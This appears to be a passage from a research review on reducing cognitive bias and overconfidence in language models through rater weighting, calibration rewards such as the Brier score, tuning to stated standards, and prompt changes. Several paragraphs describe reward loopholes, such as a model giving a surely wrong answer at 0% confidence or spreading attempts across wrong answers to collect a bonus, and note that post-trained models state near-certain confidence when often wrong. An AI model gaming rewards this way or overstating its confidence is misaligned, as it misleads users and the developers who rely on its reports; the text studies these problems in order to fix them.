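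Horter and colleagues let the rater's reliability, which standard preference training fixes at one value, vary from one comparison to the next:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β_rater × (r(a) − r(b)))

They call this number β, the same letter that RLHF uses for the penalty on departing from the reference model, but the two are separate parameters. β_rater is part of the model of the rater, and a low value means that the reward model learns little from that verdict. The penalty β applies later, when the language model trains on the finished scores, which have more influence when the penalty is low.

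The researchers set the rater's reliability with a second formula:

β_rater = σ(s × (θ − D))

Another language model estimates D, the probability that the answer the rater preferred reflects a cognitive bias. β_rater falls as D rises and equals one half when D equals θ. The parameter s controls how steeply it falls. Because D depends on the chosen answer and not just on the question, a rater who avoids the mistake on a tricky question keeps nearly full weight.

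Suppose three of four raters get the Linda problem wrong. If β_rater is 1 for all four, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer 1.1 points higher (ln 3). If β_rater is 0.02 for those three and 0.98 for the fourth, the model scores the right answer about 3.5 points higher, so one rater outweighs three. Lowering β_rater equally for everyone would only widen the wrong answer's lead, to 11 points at a β_rater of 0.1.

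When three quarters of the simulated ratings favoured the biased answer, ordinary training cut Mistral 7B's rate of unbiased answers from 42.4% to 1.8%, whereas the adjusted weights raised it to 67.6%. When five of every six ratings favoured the biased answer, the rate was still 53.5% with the adjusted weights. A Qwen3 model improved less, from 45.8% before tuning to 60.0%.

The judge in these tests was a tuned version of Mistral 7B, which saw each pair of answers in both orders and picked the more biased one. For some biases it tended to pick the wrong one, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to identify those biases and reverse its verdicts on them. It was then right 82.2% of the time. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than after ordinary training. For the four on which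 its accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one point.

The judge and the labelled examples therefore supply knowledge that the ratings lack. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't reveal which choices are mistakes. Training directly on the judge's verdicts would show whether the raters' labels still add anything. Real preference data would also be harder, because most comparisons don't come from a bias test with one answer already marked as biased. A judge that mistook a reasonable preference for a bias would discount that preference.

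### Rewarding honest confidence

Reward models tend to score an answer higher when it states high confidence, even if the answer is bad. Leng and colleagues propose two remedies that don't need an answer key. One is to train the reward model further on copies of the same answer with different confidence ratings. The high-confidence copy should score higher if raters preferred the answer, and the low-confidence copy should score higher if they rejected it.

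The other remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − average) × (c − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the answer's score without its confidence rating, "average" is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. When the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 receives 3.8 if it states 90% confidence and 2.2 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 1 receives 0.2 and 1.8 for the same ratings.

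With Llama 3 8B, this adjustment reduced the expected calibration error on everyday-knowledge questions from 0.17 to 0.05, and accuracy stayed at about 77%. It helped much less on school maths problems that the model had to answer without writing out any working, where calibration error fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The model got only 10% of these problems right, but its average stated confidence was still about 91%.

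A weakness of the formula is that the adjusted reward changes linearly with c, so the best confidence is always 100% for an above-average answer and 0% for a below-average one. Even when an answer is expected to be only slightly better than average, 100% confidence earns a higher expected reward than slight confidence.

A proper scoring rule avoids this problem, because it gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states their true confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, build one into reinforcement learning on checkable answers:

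reward = correct − (q − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is called the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

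If the penalty were used alone, a model could avoid it by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The reward for correctness removes this loophole. When the stated confidence equals the probability p that the answer is right, the expected reward is p − p × (1 − p), or p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but using it as the penalty would bring the loophole back. At p = 0.6 the expected log loss is 0.673, so the expected reward would be 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, less than the zero for an answer certain to be wrong and given with 0% confidence.

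Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training on correct answers. The last column is the average of six tests on other subjects, such as trivia and maths.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE, same kind of question | ECE, other tests |
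|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a prompt to analyse its uncertainty | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

After training on correctness alone, the model stated almost 100% confidence in nearly everything. Asking it to think about its uncertainty made little difference. Changing the reward almost eliminated the error but lowered accuracy by about one point. The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects, where the model still sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. The experiment also didn't include preference training, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would last through a later round of RLHF with a reward model that gives confident answers higher scores.

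A model's stated confidence can also depend on how it words its answer. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with the Brier reward and found that it gave different confidence ratings to answers with the same meaning. They prefer to measure confidence by how much a model's repeated answers to a question agree, and they reward the model for making that agreement informative.

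During training, the model answers each question eight times. A correct answer earns the usual reward plus a bonus equal to the share of the other answers that agree with it. A wrong answer earns only a bonus, equal to the share of the other answers that disagree with it. Suppose five of the eight answers are right. Each right answer then earns a bonus of 4/7. If the three wrong answers are all the same, each earns 5/7, but if they all differ, each earns 1. The model learns not to repeat the same wrong answer, because the repetition would look like confidence.

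On four sets of factual questions, the average calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.17 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.20 to 0.13 for Mistral 7B. Models trained with the Brier reward averaged between 0.16 and 0.20. Average accuracy stayed within two points of that of models trained on correctness alone.

Unlike the Brier score, this bonus doesn't guarantee that honest confidence earns the highest reward. Suppose a model has one plausible answer, with a probability p of being right, and all its other attempts are different wrong answers. If it gives the plausible answer in a share q of its attempts, and the bonus has the same weight as correctness, its expected reward is 1 + (2p − 1) × q². That is highest when the model always gives the answer (q = 1) if p is above 50%, and never gives it (q = 0) if p is below 50%. The formula doesn't explain the good calibration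 found in experiments. When Yu and colleagues used the bonus without the reward for correctness, accuracy fell to about 3%, because a model can earn the bonus by spreading its attempts across different wrong answers.

The method has practical limits too. In their tests, the researchers measured confidence by sampling 16 answers per question, and they tried only questions with short answers. Users would see this confidence only if the developer displayed it.

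### Teaching a stated standard by example

For choices without an answer key, a developer can pick a standard, calculate what it requires and train the model on the results. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues did this in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), using GPT-4o and a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns the second player more, but both players earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

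Before tuning, GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time as the first player, compared with 30% for people, and changing the payoffs hardly affected how often it cooperated. The researchers then tuned two versions of the model, each on 400 worked examples. In the first version's examples, the player maximised its own expected payoff. In the second version's examples, the player gave equal weight to that payoff and to what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy.

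Training only partly worked on the self-interested version. As the second player it never cooperated, which is correct by its standard, but as the first player it always cooperated, even when its own estimates favored defecting. In one game, it estimated a 50% chance that the other player would cooperate after it cooperated and a 47% chance after it defected. Each player would get 45 points if both cooperated and 15 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector would get 90 and the cooperator 10. By its estimates, cooperating would earn an average of 0.5 × 45 + 0.5 × 10 = 27.5 points, and defecting would earn 0.47 × 90 + 0.53 × 15, or about 50.

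Lu and colleagues suggest that their choice of examples caused this. They had included many games in which a self-interested first player should cooperate, in order to distinguish self-interest from other motives, and the model may have learned to cooperate regardless of the payoffs.

The self-interested standard also transferred poorly to a game in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or refuses. The version of GPT-4o tuned to be self-interested always refused an offer of 15 points, although refusing left it with 10. People accepted that offer 81% of the time and the original GPT-4o 54% of the time, so the tuning made the model's response to this offer less humanlike and less self-interested.

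OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even without this tuning. General training in reasoning may therefore teach payoff-maximising play more reliably than a few hundred examples from one game, though it doesn't let the developer choose which standard the model follows.

### Changing the prompt

Changing the prompt can reduce calibration error without retraining the model. Post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking how likely it is to be correct. On MMLU, this lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 when they measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", by 0.18 when the model stated a percentage, and by 0.26 when it used a verbal scale. The reductions on school maths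 and on questions about common misconceptions were mostly smaller, between 0.06 and 0.14. For GPT-5.2, the error on MMLU fell by 0.08 to 0.11.

Asking one extra question greatly improves the model's confidence rating, but it doesn't correct the answer or its wording, and a large error in the rating can remain. For Qwen3 4B, the error in stated percentages fell from 0.65 to about 0.46, close to the base model's error.

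Asking a model to be rational has a weaker effect. Bini and colleagues began their prompts with an instruction to "think of yourself as a rational investor" who uses expected utility. Averaged over 12 models from 2022 to 2024, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and by 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. The increase on questions about beliefs was only weakly significant.

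More detailed advice didn't help on three questions about gains, losses and probabilities. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no clear improvement. When the prompt included a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper and an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, rational answers fell by about 29 points and humanlike ones rose by about 20.

Bini and colleagues blame information overload. The models may instead have followed the behaviour described in the text despite the warning, as the models in Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiment did when they read about loss aversion. A long prompt on an unrelated subject would help distinguish these explanations, because it would add information without describing any bias.

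Lu and colleagues had similar trouble with prompts. When they told GPT-4o that it was self-interested, it kept cooperating at a high rate, and its choices still didn't respond to the payoffs the way a self-interested player's would.

### Are some biases worth keeping?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, dispute the assumption behind all of this that a less biased model is a better one. They argue that people's shortcuts often lead to good enough decisions, and that a response that looks like an error in an experiment may be sensible in ordinary life. For example, a doctor may say that 90% of patients survive a treatment, rather than that 10% die, because the treatment compares well with the alternatives. A patient who is reassured by this wording has then correctly inferred that the treatment is a relatively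 good one.

Dentella and colleagues also argue that removing a bias doesn't make a model neutral. If a self-driving car tends to stay on course even when swerving would kill fewer people, "correcting" it means deciding that the number of deaths should determine what the car does. They suggest that developers could keep the biases that work well in practice, but acknowledge that which biases work well depends on the situation and on who judges the outcome.

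Horter and colleagues reply that they reinterpret people's preferences only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that users may accept a model's biased advice without much questioning, so a shortcut that works well for one person could do harm when a model repeats it to many people.

The objection is strong for attitudes to risk and moral choices. Lu and colleagues' two versions of GPT-4o had different standards, and rationality alone doesn't determine which to use.

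The objection is much weaker for the errors that post-training most clearly adds. Stating 99% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time misleads users whatever their values. The usefulness of human shortcuts can't justify a tendency to answer "no" that people mostly lack, especially when it leads a model to recommend opposite actions depending on how the question is worded. And a model could still use what a doctor's choice of words implies without changing its advice when a user merely rephrases a question.

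The experiments can't show how much is lost or gained overall. They measured calibration, agreement with an answer key or consistency with a chosen standard, but none tested whether people made better decisions with a corrected model's advice.

### When the aim is to imitate people

A researcher who uses a model to predict human behaviour needs the opposite correction, one that leads the model to make human mistakes about as often as people do. Horter and colleagues' method would harm these predictions because it discounts the majority's answer to the Linda problem, which is the answer a simulation has to predict.

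Bini and colleagues also told models to think of themselves as real-world retail investors. This reduced rational answers about preferences by 3.9 points and had no clear effect on answers about beliefs. But making a model less rational isn't enough to make its errors humanlike, because its irrational answers may still differ from people's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, models can cooperate much more or much less often than people do. When the first player had cooperated, 31% of people cooperated in return. GPT-4o did so 98% of the time, its self-interested version never did, and its moral version did 89% of the time. Centaur's developers trained their model on records of what people chose, an approach that directly targets the human rate.
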